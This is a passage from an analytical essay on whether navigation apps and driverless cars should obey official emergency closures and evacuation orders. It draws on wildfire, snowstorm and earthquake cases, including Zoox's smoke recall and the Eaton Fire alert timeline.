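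The change still came at a terrible time. Days earlier, an unauthorised DJI drone had hit a Super Scooper, a water-dropping plane, during the Los Angeles wildfires. PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025) found the change surprising while drones were interfering with the firefighting and DJI faced a possible ban in the United States. The Droning Company thought the collision might raise doubts about whether some pilots could follow the rules.

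However, the drone hit the plane while the old system was still in place, so the collision isn't evidence of what happens when a company replaces fences with warnings. If anything, it shows that the old system didn't keep every drone away from a fire, although the fence may not have covered that area. A comparison of illegal flights before and after the change would be much better evidence. By January 2025 DJI had a year of experience in Europe, but its announcement gives no such figures.

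The override is also harder to justify for drones than for cars. An app that wrongly blocks a road could cut off a family's escape from a fire, while a hobbyist wrongly grounded by DJI's software misses an afternoon's filming. Remote ID may help the police find a reckless pilot, but it doesn't protect the plane's crew. Someone could reasonably support Waze's override and still think DJI should have kept an enforced fence around active wildfires.

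### Cars that miss the smoke

Waze and DJI both work from a zone that someone has already drawn, but driverless cars often reach an emergency before anyone has drawn one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has lost patience with how these cars handle emergencies.

In a letter to developers dated 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". The letter names no company, but *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (Axios, 2026) says he clearly meant Waymo above all. Earlier in the year, a Waymo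 picking up a passenger near a mass shooting in Austin had blocked an ambulance (Axios, 2026).

Nothing on Morrison's list is sent to a car as data. A flare on the road is meant for anyone driving towards it. Human drivers are expected to understand it without a call from the fire department, and Morrison wants driverless cars to do the same.

This supports only part of the case for independent judgement. Morrison wrote that the technology must support first responders and "get out of the way". He didn't suggest that a car could check a fire captain's message against its own sensor data and decline to obey. A company can have a duty both to detect fires and to obey orders, so NHTSA's letter is compatible with California's rule.

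### The Zoox recall

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had an incident of this kind less than three weeks before the letter. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), on 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox car came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, which nobody had marked with cones. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it out, and the firefighters then placed cones across two of the three lanes. The incident happened in Las Vegas and nobody was hurt, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*.

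Zoox found that its software might fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke. It recalled all 105 cars running that software by sending them an update on 15 July. Zoox's safety committee had decided on the recall on 7 July, the day before the date on Morrison's letter, though The Next Web presented the recall as coming directly after Morrison's demand. NHTSA probably still had some influence, because Zoox had been discussing the incident with the agency since late June.

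Until the update was ready, Zoox strengthened what it called its "existing operational measures" for keeping cars away from active fires. The recall report doesn't explain these measures, but if the cars couldn't reliably detect smoke, the company presumably had to learn about fires another way, such as from its own staff or official reports.

Zoox said this was the only such incident it had experienced. That is somewhat reassuring, but a fleet of just 105 cars would not encounter many fires.

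### What came of the meetings

NHTSA promised to schedule meetings with developers by the end of July. The fullest public account of them is Morrison's *SAE ATS Keynote*, a speech given at about that time to an engineering conference in San Diego. Morrison said that several developers had sent plans, one had issued a recall, and meetings with several companies were starting that morning. Morrison called the talks so far "fruitful" but didn't describe any company's plan. Morrison also announced that Zoox had won the country's first exemption to run a commercial passenger service with a purpose-built robotaxi, which has no manual controls.

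The plans matter because companies could respond in different ways. Axios identified two options, better technology or more remote staff who can quickly move a car out of the way. More remote staff would have helped in Las Vegas only after the car had entered the scene.

NHTSA is also rewriting its voluntary 2017 guidance for developers, and the new version will have a chapter on emergency responders. According to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, the agency will publish drafts one chapter at a time and take comments for a year, so a final text looks unlikely before the second half of 2027. City transport officials have used the consultation to press for first responders' needs, as NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) explains.

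A binding standard would take longer. NHTSA has started a three-year, $5 million partnership with an affiliate of the engineering body SAE to develop one, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Morrison wants draft standards for driving competence within the first year. Federal law requires any such test to be objective and repeatable. That is harder to achieve for smoke than for braking distance, because smoke varies in thickness and colour and drifts with the wind.

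Some in the industry also want rules. Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, told Fox Business in August that driverless cars need regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation*).

### Before anyone has sent a message

The Las Vegas fire shows why a car can't simply wait for orders. The firefighters hadn't yet put out cones, and nothing in Zoox's account suggests that anyone had sent the company a message. Many emergencies begin this way. The first crew on the scene is busy fighting the fire, and responders are "not bringing extra people" with them, as Morrison said in remarks reported by Transport Topics (2026).

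Even if officials send a message immediately, California allows a company two minutes to pass it on to its cars. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers a mile in that time, so any car within a mile of a fire could reach it before receiving instructions. Officials may never send a message about a kitchen fire or a two-car crash, because the crew will have left before it seems worth sending one.

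So a law requiring cars to obey official orders, however strict, can't replace their ability to perceive hazards. A car that obeyed every official message but couldn't recognise smoke would still have driven into the scene in Las Vegas.

### When the street still looks safe

A car's own sensors, by contrast, can miss a danger that is still on its way. Officials often order people to leave an area before a threat reaches it, such as a fire two ridges away when the wind is about to turn, or a river that will flood overnight. The car's cameras show an ordinary street. Traffic data can also mislead, because the roads empty once residents have left and the remaining cars move quickly. A routing system that uses only travel times could therefore send cars through an evacuated neighbourhood as a short cut.

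Some dangers never become visible. Ordinary driving cameras can't detect a gas leak, and a street can look quiet while police are looking for a gunman in one of the houses.

A good system of independent judgement would use the order as evidence, of course. The trouble comes if it lets a clear view count for too much. Suppose that, given an evacuation order, there is a 30% chance that fire will reach a certain street that day. A car's cameras detect no smoke. If the fire is coming, the street might still look clear 80% of the time, and if it isn't, 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of fire is now:

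(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 27%

These numbers are invented, but the small change is realistic. A street usually looks clear until shortly before the fire arrives, so a clear view is weak evidence that the fire isn't coming. A system that reasoned properly would almost always stay out, as an obedient one would. The two would differ mainly when the system had direct evidence about the order, such as a cancellation that had reached one feed but not another.

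The software may also not be good enough to trust. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety. The agency uses recall queries to check whether an earlier recall fixed the problem. American school buses are large and yellow, with flashing lights and a stop sign that swings out from the side. If Waymo's software still has trouble with them, it is hard to be confident that it can handle a fire scene, which has no standard appearance.

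One way to combine the two approaches is to let the car's own judgement add restrictions but not remove them. The car would keep out of an area when its sensors detected smoke, even if no one had sent an order, but it couldn't enter an area closed by an order just because the street looked clear. This works well for deciding whether to enter an area, but less well once the car is inside, because there may be no cautious choice. Stopping can block a fire engine, and driving on can take the car into the smoke.

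When a driverless car is ordered out of an area, it may be best to require it to leave but let it choose the route. California's rule already allows this, since it requires a company to direct its cars to leave but doesn't specify the road. If the nearest exit is full of smoke, the car can take another and still comply with the order.

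## Would obedience have prevented the known routing failures?

Obedience would have prevented some of the known routing failures, but fewer than a reader of the headlines would expect. In several of them, the app had already routed drivers around a closed road, and the trouble began with the detour. The best-documented cases involve drivers following directions on their phones, not driverless cars.

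The evidence is uneven. Police and sheriffs often blame "GPS" without naming an app, and the most alarming accounts tend to be unverified social media posts. No deaths are known from these detours, unlike the broken-bridge cases, where people died and lawsuits followed.

### The Skirball Fire, December 2017

On Wednesday 6 December 2017, the Skirball Fire shut Interstate 405, the main highway through the hills on the west side of Los Angeles. Officials ordered people to leave parts of Bel Air, a neighbourhood beside the highway. By Thursday morning, residents had left more than 700 homes and the fire had destroyed four, according to Mashable's *LAPD says navigation apps steered people to neighborhoods on fire* (2017). The mayor also declared a local emergency, but the declaration contained nothing a navigation app could act on.

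USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017) describes how a reporter asked Waze for a route to the Getty Center museum that avoided the closed highway. The app suggested back streets through Bel Air and a turn onto Bellagio Road. A police officer at that turn was stopping cars because the road led into the fire. Waze showed neither the roadblock nor the fire.

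According to a city council motion by Koretz (2017), who represented the area, the open roads had filled with cars, and routing apps recommended streets inside the evacuation areas "because the data indicated there was no traffic". Those streets were empty because the residents had fled.

Nobody had sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone, according to KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017). The city sent road closures to Waze, but each one went through several checks, starting with officers in the field. The city's transport department didn't work with Google Maps, though Google Maps took some alerts from Waze. So an app that obeyed every signal it received would still have sent the reporter to Bellagio Road on Wednesday morning. By Thursday, Waze and the city had closed about 110 stretches of road.

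If the city had sent the zone early on Wednesday, obedience would have kept most of the through traffic out. A default that drivers could override would probably have worked nearly as well, because these drivers wanted to get round a traffic jam and had no particular reason to be in Bel Air. Waze later added evacuation zones designed for this situation.

Somebody would still have had to convert the order into an area on a map. When the mayor lifted some evacuations on Thursday night, the announcement reported by LAist let residents of Roscomare Road return "except Linda Flora Drive at Roscomare". A local would understand that, but a program needs coordinates. The City of Los Angeles Emergency Management Department also issued an alert that rated the fire as severe, immediate and observed, but those ratings don't specify which streets a router should block.

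Officials confirmed that the apps had caused trouble but reported no injuries. Slate's *Can You Trust Waze During an Emergency Like the California Wildfires?* (2017) reported that officials at roadblocks had to turn back drivers whom apps had sent there. Koretz also complained in the motion about congestion where officials were closing streets, according to Orange County Register's *Waze, Google Maps make traffic matters worse during Skirball and Creek fires* (2017). Early reports said police had told drivers to avoid navigation apps, but a police spokesman said in CBS News' *Navigation apps could pose risk in California wildfires* (2017) that drivers should use them "with caution anywhere near the fires".

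One user posted that Waze was taking people straight into burning neighbourhoods, and another that it had offered to save eight minutes by going through a wildfire. A third complained that Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps would all still send drivers along the 405. If the third post was accurate, the apps had missed the closure of one of the busiest highways in the country. Obeying the closure would have corrected that mistake, but it would also have sent more drivers through Bel Air to find a way round.

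Koretz asked two city departments to report on how they could work with the apps' developers. The motion was still in committee in July 2018, when the Bel Air-Beverly Crest Neighborhood Council (2018) wrote in support of it. ABC7 News reported the same complaint after the Getty and Palisades fires of 2019.

### The Sierra Nevada storm, December 2021

In late December 2021 a snowstorm closed 81 miles of Interstate 80 and about 50 miles of Highway 50, the two main roads over the mountains near Lake Tahoe. The New York Times' *Snow Closed the Highways. GPS Mapped a Harrowing Detour* (2021) follows Wendy Becktold, who was driving to Reno on 27 December. Google Maps directed her up Quincy-La Porte Road, a mountain road in Plumas County that closes every winter. A worker in a safety vest waved off her car and the many behind it, and told her, "Everybody just keeps showing me their phones." She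 turned back about 150 miles into a 200-mile trip.

Google evidently knew about the highway closures, since they were the reason it offered her the mountain road. It was also showing drivers a winter storm warning. But it didn't have the closure of Quincy-La Porte Road. Becktold said the map didn't mark the road as closed on Monday but did by Wednesday. Obedience would have prevented this failure if Google had known about that closure. Google didn't need a fast feed to get it, because the road closes every year and the county could have sent the dates in the autumn.

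That Monday night, a family of five from Southern California got their rented pickup truck stuck on a snowy dirt road near Reno and waited two hours for rescuers. According to the sheriff's office, they had followed their GPS past illuminated signs telling people not to use the Dog Valley and Henness Pass roads. It isn't known which app they were using.

The Washoe County Sheriff's Office (2021) named both roads in a warning to drivers on 21 December, six days before the family got stuck. Its rescue teams had responded to eleven calls from people stranded on backcountry roads the previous winter. But the warning was a press release about roads to avoid, not a closure in a data feed. Obedience would have kept the family out only if the app had received the warning and treated it as a ban.

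Some drivers may have taken side roads without an app's prompting. A spokesman for Caltrans, California's transport department, said people were using side roads to "try and sneak past the closures", according to SFGATE's *Google Maps may have led Tahoe travelers astray in snowstorm* (2021). Crystal Kolden, a fire scientist at the University of California, Merced, posted a screenshot of a Google route along a narrow forest road and accused the company of sending people "to their death in a severe blizzard". The screenshot is good evidence that Google offered the route, but not of how many people took it. Wyatt, in the newspaper column *Would you trust Google Maps to know more than Caltrans or CHP?*, put the number who trusted the app that Monday at "literally hundreds", but this is not an official count.

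### How obeying one closure creates the danger

Suppose four routes lead from the foothills to Reno, and an app picks the fastest one that isn't closed. Interstate 80 takes 120 minutes, Highway 50 takes 150, a forest road takes 195, and a long detour on other highways takes 330. These times are invented. The forest road's time is based on summer conditions, because so few cars use the road in winter that the app has no recent speeds for it.

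| Roads the app removes | Fastest route left | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Interstate 80 | 120 |
| Interstate 80 | Highway 50 | 150 |
| Both highways | Forest road | 195 |
| Both highways and the forest road | Long way round | 330 |
| All four | None | – |

The app in the third row obeys every closure it receives and sends the driver into the snow. An app that ignored them all would send the driver up Interstate 80 to a barrier. The driver would lose an afternoon but be much safer, because the trip would end on a major road with other people around.

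Telling the app that the forest road might be slow doesn't help much either. Suppose drivers who take it have a one in ten chance of getting stuck for 12 hours, or 720 minutes. The expected time is then 195 + 0.1 × 720 = 267 minutes, which is still less than the 330 minutes for the long way round. A system that compared only average times would not switch routes until the chance of getting stuck exceeded (330 − 195) ÷ 720, or about 19%. Most parents would refuse a far smaller chance of spending the night in a snowdrift with their children.

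An app that estimates road conditions from its users' speeds may also fail to detect that a forest road is impassable until the first few drivers have got stuck on it.

### The Google engineer's reply

Sören Meyer-Eppler, a Google engineer who had worked on the problem, replied to Kolden's post. The Map Room's *Google Rerouted Traffic Up Poorly Maintained Mountain Roads During a Blizzard* (2022) reported that he pointed to the difficulty of finding timely data and the risk of false positives (roads that the app treats as closed when drivers could safely use them). He also objected to the idea that a company should offer no directions unless it could get every closure right. "Consider that we don't know a priori which mistake is potentially dangerous," he wrote.

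He was right about false positives. British Columbia's transport ministry had to tell drivers four times in a month that the Coquihalla, a mountain highway, was open when Google Maps showed it as closed, according to CTV News' *The Coquihalla is likely not closed when Google Maps says it is*. A false closure can also cause a bad detour. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google Maps wrongly showed Scotland's A9 as closed and sent its traffic down a single-track road, trapping people in three villages.

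The argument from timely data is weaker for the Sierra roads. The sheriff had named two of them nearly a week earlier, and the third closes every winter, so Google could have known in advance which mistake was dangerous. In the invented example, wrongly hiding a passable forest road delays the driver by 135 minutes, while wrongly offering an impassable one may strand the driver in the snow overnight. When the second error is so much worse, the app should hide the road in winter unless it has good evidence that the road is clear.

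Meyer-Eppler's point is stronger for the many back roads that no sheriff has named. Some of them are good detours, and a company in another state may have no way to tell which.

### The Washington passes, January 2022

Less than two weeks after Becktold's trip, heavy snow closed every main highway across Washington's Cascade mountains. On 6 January the default route from Seattle to Easton, just beyond the passes, used several forest roads, according to FOX Weather's *Washington police urge caution against using Google, Apple Map detours* (2022). Sergeant Darren Wright of the State Patrol called those roads "extremely dangerous", with no room to turn round and little phone signal.

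For part of that day, mudslides also blocked the usual fallback, a detour of several hours through Oregon. State transport officials said that crossing the state was "almost completely impossible", according to FOX Weather's *Cross-state travel in Washington 'almost completely impossible'*, but the apps still offered a way across.

In this case the bad route is well documented, but any resulting harm is not. Wright had heard reports of off-road vehicles getting stuck, but their drivers may have gone up there on purpose. Google replied that it was updating routes using details from local authorities, driver feedback and sudden changes in traffic.

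As in the Sierra, the app had apparently removed the closed highways, so obeying those closures more strictly would have changed nothing. Following Wright's advice to stay off the forest roads would have helped, but he gave it as a warning to the public.

### Snow, fire and flood in 2025 and 2026

The same thing happened in Arizona on 7 March 2025. Snow and ice closed Interstate 40, and drivers trying to get round it got stuck in snow and mud on Drake Road. Deputies and volunteers rescued several of them overnight. In YCSO's *The snow came, and so did the rescue calls for stranded motorists!* (2025), the county sheriff's office blamed drivers who followed directions from their phones, without naming an app, and called this an "ongoing issue" whenever the interstate closes in snow.

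Unlike Henness Pass Road, Drake Road was officially closed. If the apps had received and obeyed the closure, they wouldn't have suggested the road. This is about the best case for obedience in the record, but it still depends on someone having sent the second closure as well as the first.

More recent fires provide less evidence about routing. Waze's *Building Resilient Communities* reports that Waze closed about 5,000 stretches of road and displayed 195 evacuation zones during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. The apps had far less data during the Skirball Fire, though that fire was also much smaller. About 17,100 drivers viewed the zones, but Waze doesn't say how many would otherwise have driven into them.

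Some of the worst traffic formed before officials had issued any order for an app to obey. LAist's *Chaos, conflict and drones* describes an official report on the January 2025 Palisades Fire, which found that evacuation orders went out late and that people fled without traffic control and blocked routes to the fire. When the Timber Fire threatened Big Sur in August 2026, officials urged visitors to stay away while Highway 1 was still open, according to KQED. An app that obeyed every closure would have kept sending tourists there.

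The December 2025 floods in Washington state had killed one person by mid-month, a man who drove past warning signs into a flooded area, according to OPB's *Damage from record flooding in Washington state is profound* (2025). Nothing ties his route to an app, so his death should not be counted as a routing failure. There seems to be no clear case of an app sending people into danger during the 2025 or 2026 hurricane seasons.

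Sheriffs still repeat the advice. In July 2026 the sheriff's office in Malheur County, Oregon, told travellers to use only officially posted detours in an emergency (Bagett, 2026). Apps that take closures from Esri's tool work out their own detours instead of using the posted ones.

### When the map is wrong

A case in Coldstream, British Columbia, is often described as a similar failure, but it involved no emergency. In February 2026, the district closed part of Aberdeen Road for sewer works, as Vernon Matters' *Google Maps showing incorrect routes around Aberdeen Rd. closure* (2026) reported. Google Maps then directed people heading for nearby streets across private property and open fields. The correct route was still Aberdeen Road, entered from the Highway 6 end, according to the District of Coldstream's *Aberdeen Road Closure Update*.

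The district's notice doesn't mention any harm. In a later retelling, *Canadian authorities warn drivers to be careful using Google Maps*, Renesis (2026) says several drivers got stuck in muddy fields, which may be true, but officials didn't confirm it. It isn't clear what closure data Google had. Its map may have shown too much of Aberdeen Road as closed, or it may have included farm tracks as streets. Either way, Google needed a correct map, and obeying the closure more strictly wouldn't have helped.

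Roadworks on Interstate 90 in Washington led to a similar mistake. The state transport department, WSDOT, moved the eastbound lanes to the other side of the highway and kept them open. Google Maps and Apple Maps treated the shift as a closure, according to Q13 FOX's *WSDOT*, and sent drivers onto forest roads that didn't go through. Some drivers needed a tow. WSDOT emailed Apple several times without a reply, and the bad directions lasted about a month, as The Chronicle's *Apple Maps redirected drivers off Interstate 90 onto dirt road* reported.

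This is a point in favour of obedience. The apps had inferred something false about a road, and the agency in charge of the road was telling the companies so. A rule giving official corrections priority over a company's guesses would have ended the problem in early October.

### Three remedies

**Closing the whole area.** Wyoming has tried something close to this. In December 2022, nine motorists were stranded in a blizzard in Sweetwater County after their navigation systems sent them onto unmaintained dirt roads, according to Orr (2023), in *Google Maps Still Sending Drivers To Unmaintained Dirt Roads During Blizzards*. A storm in 2023 led to 28 search-and-rescue missions in the county, which the state transport department, WYDOT (2024), attributed to both road closures and bad detours. In April 2024, WYDOT announced that Google would take its closure data, including the local closures WYDOT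 collects from counties. Some counties also wanted to add seasonally closed or unploughed roads, according to Cowboy State Daily's *WYDOT Wants To Stop Google Leaving Motorists Stranded In Nowhere Wyoming* (2024).

In the invented example, this removes the forest road and sends the driver the long way. It is the most dependable remedy because the app doesn't have to work out anything about snow. But somebody has to know about every side road and have the authority to close it. In the Sierra, the state ran the interstate, Quincy-La Porte Road was a county road, and the warnings about Henness Pass came from a Nevada sheriff and the Forest Service.

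It also shuts out people who need to get through. Wyoming lets travellers apply to pass a closed gate on particular stretches, for instance to get home from work, though the trooper at the gate can still refuse. An app has no trooper to make that decision. The closed area also has to come from an official. Google draws its own outlines of wildfires from satellite data, but *SOS Alerts, wildfire estimated impacted areas* warns that the outline isn't an evacuation zone. An app that closed every road inside it would be enforcing Google's estimate rather than an official order.

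If Interstate 80 closes for roadworks, a forest road may be a good detour, but if it closes for snow, a higher, unploughed road is probably worse than the interstate. If closure notices included the reason, a routing app could add a time penalty to unploughed roads near a snow closure. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed 135 minutes before the app chose the longer route.

This has a great advantage over closing the area because no official has to list the side roads. However, the app has to judge how far the danger extends, which is fairly easy for snow, since it tends to be deeper at higher elevations, but much harder for a fire in a shifting wind. Jalopnik's *Google Maps Directed Drivers Down Dangerous Roads During Record Lake Tahoe Snowfall* (2021) discussed a related idea, a third road status between open and closed that would tell drivers to proceed with caution.

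Drivers also benefit from knowing the reason for a detour. The day after the Skirball Fire began, USA Today asked Waze for a route from Los Angeles to Santa Paula, near another fire. Waze offered back roads instead of the usual highways without indicating whether it was avoiding a fire. A driver who didn't know the reason might easily have turned back towards the highway to save time.

**A program could answer that no safe route exists.** This was nearly the correct answer for several hours in Washington in January 2022. It was also close to Caltrans's advice in the Sierra, where a spokeswoman recommended that people stay put until the highways reopened. A program can easily give this answer once it has removed every unsafe road, as in the last row of the example. Deciding that the forest road is unsafe is harder, so this remedy depends on one of the other two.

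Drivers may not accept an app's refusal to give a route, and they can open another app instead. Refusal therefore works well only if the main companies share the same closures. When WYDOT announced its agreement with Google, it was still hoping to finalise one with Apple.

A family fleeing a fire needs the least dangerous route out, even if no road is safe. An app that refused to choose one would leave them to guess, which could be deadly. An app could reasonably refuse to route a skier over a closed pass, but it should never refuse to route someone out of an evacuation zone.

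For snow, the best combination is probably to mark seasonal roads as closed in the data before winter starts and have the app tell drivers when no route is left. For fire, an agency should close the area to incoming traffic, give the reason, and keep the exit routes open. Neither approach would have helped in Coldstream, as the last row of this table indicates.

| Cause | Cases | Would obedience have helped? |
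|---|---|---|
| The evacuation zone never reached the apps | Skirball Fire, 2017 | Only if the city had sent the zone |
| The detour was closed too, but the app still offered it | Quincy-La Porte Road, 2021; Drake Road, 2025 | Yes, once the app had the second closure |
| The detour was dangerous, but officials had only warned against it or nobody maintained it | Henness Pass Road, 2021; Washington passes, 2022; Sweetwater County, 2022 | Only if the app treated such roads as closed |
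| The apps took an open road for a closed one | Interstate 90 roadworks | Yes, if the companies had acted on the state's correction |
| The map showed a way through that wasn't a public road | Coldstream, 2026 | No |

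## How fast an official signal arrives

An evacuation order may reach an app hours after the danger begins. In the Skirball Fire, the evacuation zone never reached the apps. When a signal does arrive, the benefit of automatic obedience depends on how much time officials had already lost.

After a hazard begins, officials have to learn of it, decide what to order, and write and send the message. A service such as Waze then receives the message, and a phone or car acts on it. Requiring AI systems to obey speeds up only the end of this process, where a driver or a company might otherwise hesitate. For instance, the time limit in California's two-minute rule for driverless cars starts only when an official's message reaches the company.

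### The Eaton Fire

The Eaton Fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on 7 January 2025 in the mountains above Altadena, a community north of Pasadena, California. The first evacuation orders went out at 7:26 p.m., according to Los Angeles County's summary of its after-action report. In Altadena, they covered only neighbourhoods east of Lake Avenue, a north-south street. People west of Lake Avenue got no order until 3:25 a.m., about nine hours after the fire began. LAist reported that all but one of the fire's 19 deaths occurred west of the street.

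Wind had grounded the firefighting aircraft by 6:45 p.m., so commanders couldn't see what the fire was doing in the dark canyons. The fire spread east at first, as a 1993 fire in the same mountains had done, and most of the early damage was on that side. But there were signs it was spreading west as early as 9:30 p.m., according to a state-commissioned timeline reported by the Los Angeles Times. The rest of the sequence comes from Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), which the county commissioned at the fire department's request.

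| Step | When | Time taken | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders learn that the fire is moving west | 9:30 p.m. to 2:18 a.m. | 4 hours 48 minutes | Satellite images, or a live map of emergency calls |
| They choose the zones and tell the alert office | 2:18 to about 3:00 a.m. | 42 minutes | Rules agreed beforehand |
| The alert office writes and sends the orders | About 3:00 to 3:25 a.m. | 25 minutes | Software that lets a commander select zones and send |
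| An app takes in the order | After 3:25 a.m. | A few minutes, if it reads a feed | A feed that sends orders at once |
| The phone or car acts | After that | Seconds | Almost nothing |

Learning of the danger took about 80% of the time between the first signs and the order. Even an app that obeyed the order instantly would have saved only a few minutes out of nearly six hours. An app that relied on someone reading an email, as Waze has for some evacuation zones, might have lost more than a few minutes at 3:30 a.m.

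Automation could have done much more in the middle of the chain. A commander at the command post heard on the radio that the fire was spreading in both directions along the mountains, and chose the zones with a representative of the county's emergency office. The representative passed them to colleagues at the operations centre, who prepared and sent the messages. The county had drawn and named the zones long before the fire, so a commander with the right software and the authority to use it might have sent the order in a few minutes. Someone would still have to make the decision, and software cannot settle who is entitled to do so.

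McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), a summary of Los Angeles County's after-action report, found no single point of failure. It attributed the failures to contradictory policies about who could order an evacuation, an emergency office with only 37 full-time staff, and technology that kept departments from sharing information.

### Could commanders have known sooner?

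Citygate concluded that they couldn't reasonably have done so. It found "no failure" by the commanders and noted that the main fire front didn't cross Lake Avenue until about 5:13 a.m., well after the order. The Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) went further, stating that the orders "were not delayed".

Both claims depend heavily on the main front. Embers were blowing ahead of it, and by Citygate Associates' own timeline a fire chief reported a burning structure west of Lake Avenue at 11:49 p.m. A sheriff's deputy reported a house on fire there at 12:55 a.m. By 2:33 a.m. a police officer described a whole block in flames, 52 minutes before anyone on that block received an order. The commanders were dealing with about 30 new building fires between 1:00 and 2:00 a.m., so they understandably missed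 the pattern. A program that plotted each address on a map might have made it easier to see.

Some field staff recalled suggesting on a call shortly before midnight that the order should cover the Altadena foothills as far west as La Cañada, but the commanders didn't remember this. Text messages sent just after the call named only two zones, both on the eastern side and already under orders. McChrystal Group's *Amendment to After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) concluded that the texts "do not confirm" the suggestion. They don't rule it out either, since nobody has a recording of the call. If the suggestion was made, the county lost about three hours before deciding to issue the order, and faster alerts wouldn't have recovered that time.

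A simple rule of warning every zone next to one under an evacuation order might have helped more than any app. In January 2025 the county had no such policy, though officials sometimes sent these warnings. At 9:00 p.m. they ordered two zones just east of Lake Avenue to evacuate. According to the Los Angeles Times, the zones across the street never got a warning. Under an automatic rule, they would have received one at 9:00 p.m., more than six hours before their evacuation order.

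Most neighbouring zones don't burn, so the rule leads to needless warnings, and people who receive many of them may stop packing. Automation is still useful here because tired people no longer have to remember to make the decision, and they remain free to order an evacuation sooner.

The California State Auditor was more critical of the alerts in December 2026. All 19 deaths occurred in nine groups of zones that received phone alerts only when the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived, according to *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026). Another Eaton zone and three zones in the Palisades Fire, which burned at the same time, received no phone alert for their evacuation orders, so an app that depended on those alerts would never have received the orders.

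This doesn't prove that earlier alerts would have saved those who died. The auditors didn't conclude that about the seven deaths in Palisades zones that were alerted late or not at all, and the same caution seems right for Altadena. Most of the 31 people who died in the two fires were over 50 or had potential disabilities. Some may have needed a ride and help getting down the stairs, and a faster message could have helped them only if someone was free to come. The state's attorney general is still investigating the response, according to Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*.

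### When seconds decide

BART, the rail system of the San Francisco Bay Area, slows its trains automatically when an earthquake early warning system signals that the ground is about to shake. Nobody at BART confirms the warning first, because there isn't time.

An earthquake sends out a fast, fairly weak wave followed by a slower one that does most of the damage. Sensors near the source detect the fast wave, software estimates the earthquake's size and location, and the system sends a message over ordinary communications links, which are far faster than either wave. Officials don't have to learn of the danger, make a decision or write anything during the earthquake, because they approved the system and its thresholds beforehand.

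The damaging wave travels at roughly 2.2 miles a second. Suppose a train is 40 miles from the source and the message reaches it five seconds after the earthquake begins:

warning time = 40 ÷ 2.2 − 5 ≈ 13 seconds

If the train is going 70 miles an hour, brakes immediately and slows by 3 miles an hour each second, it will be going about 31 when the strong shaking arrives, with a fifth of its original kinetic energy. If a controller takes ten seconds to confirm the warning first, the train will still be going about 61. A one-minute check would end well after the shaking had begun.

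Measured warning times are similarly short. In the Napa earthquake of August 2014, a prototype of the system gave Berkeley, about 25 miles away, between five and ten seconds. The earthquake struck in the middle of the night, when BART had no passenger trains running. In Japan's great earthquake of March 2011, which began well out at sea, the public warning came at least 15 seconds before strong shaking in the region nearest the source.

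Within about 11 miles of the source, where the shaking is often worst, the train in the example would get no warning, so automatic obedience couldn't help it.

BART's rule works because slowing a train is safe almost anywhere on the line and does little harm if the warning is false, as some are. A car already inside a wildfire may have no such safe option.

### What a human check costs

Official notice of most road closures arrives more slowly than in an earthquake but faster than in the Eaton Fire. Suppose an app sends 20 cars a minute toward a road that police have just closed. If notice of the closure takes 15 minutes to reach the app, 300 cars will have set off toward the closed road. At 25 feet per car, they would form a queue about 1.4 miles long, possibly on the road the fire engines need.

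Suppose the company wants an employee to check each closure before the app obeys it. The table shows the extra cars that result, and compares how long the check takes with the 67 minutes between the 2:18 a.m. radio report and the Eaton order.

| Length of check | Extra cars sent toward the closure | Addition to the 67 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 | 1.5% |
| 5 minutes | 100 | 7% |
| 15 minutes | 300 | 22% |

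A one-minute check is worth the delay in either case if it catches serious mistakes. A 15-minute check is hard to justify for a busy road, and the wait could be longer in a large emergency, when hundreds of closures may arrive at once and the employees would have to check them in turn.

The company could instead obey first and check afterwards. Real closures would then take effect at once, and a false one would last only until the employee removed it. Suppose 5 of every 100 closures are false and each check takes five minutes. Over 100 closures, checking first would send 9,500 cars toward roads that really are closed, while checking afterwards would send 500 cars on needless detours.

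That comparison favours obeying first by a wide margin, but it assumes that the detours are safe. If the only way round is an unploughed forest road, 100 needless detours could be worse than 100 cars waiting at a barrier. A company could reasonably apply closures immediately where the alternative is another main road, and have someone check them first where it isn't.

An evacuation order is harder to take back than a road closure. If a correction comes five minutes later, people may already have left home, and some may have crashed or blocked a junction. An app can still show people the order and its source immediately while an employee checks whether the app should also change their routes.

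### Acting before there is an order

Officials may be slow to learn of a fire, so an AI system could act on other evidence before they issue a warning or order. The Eaton Fire gives some idea of how well this would have worked.

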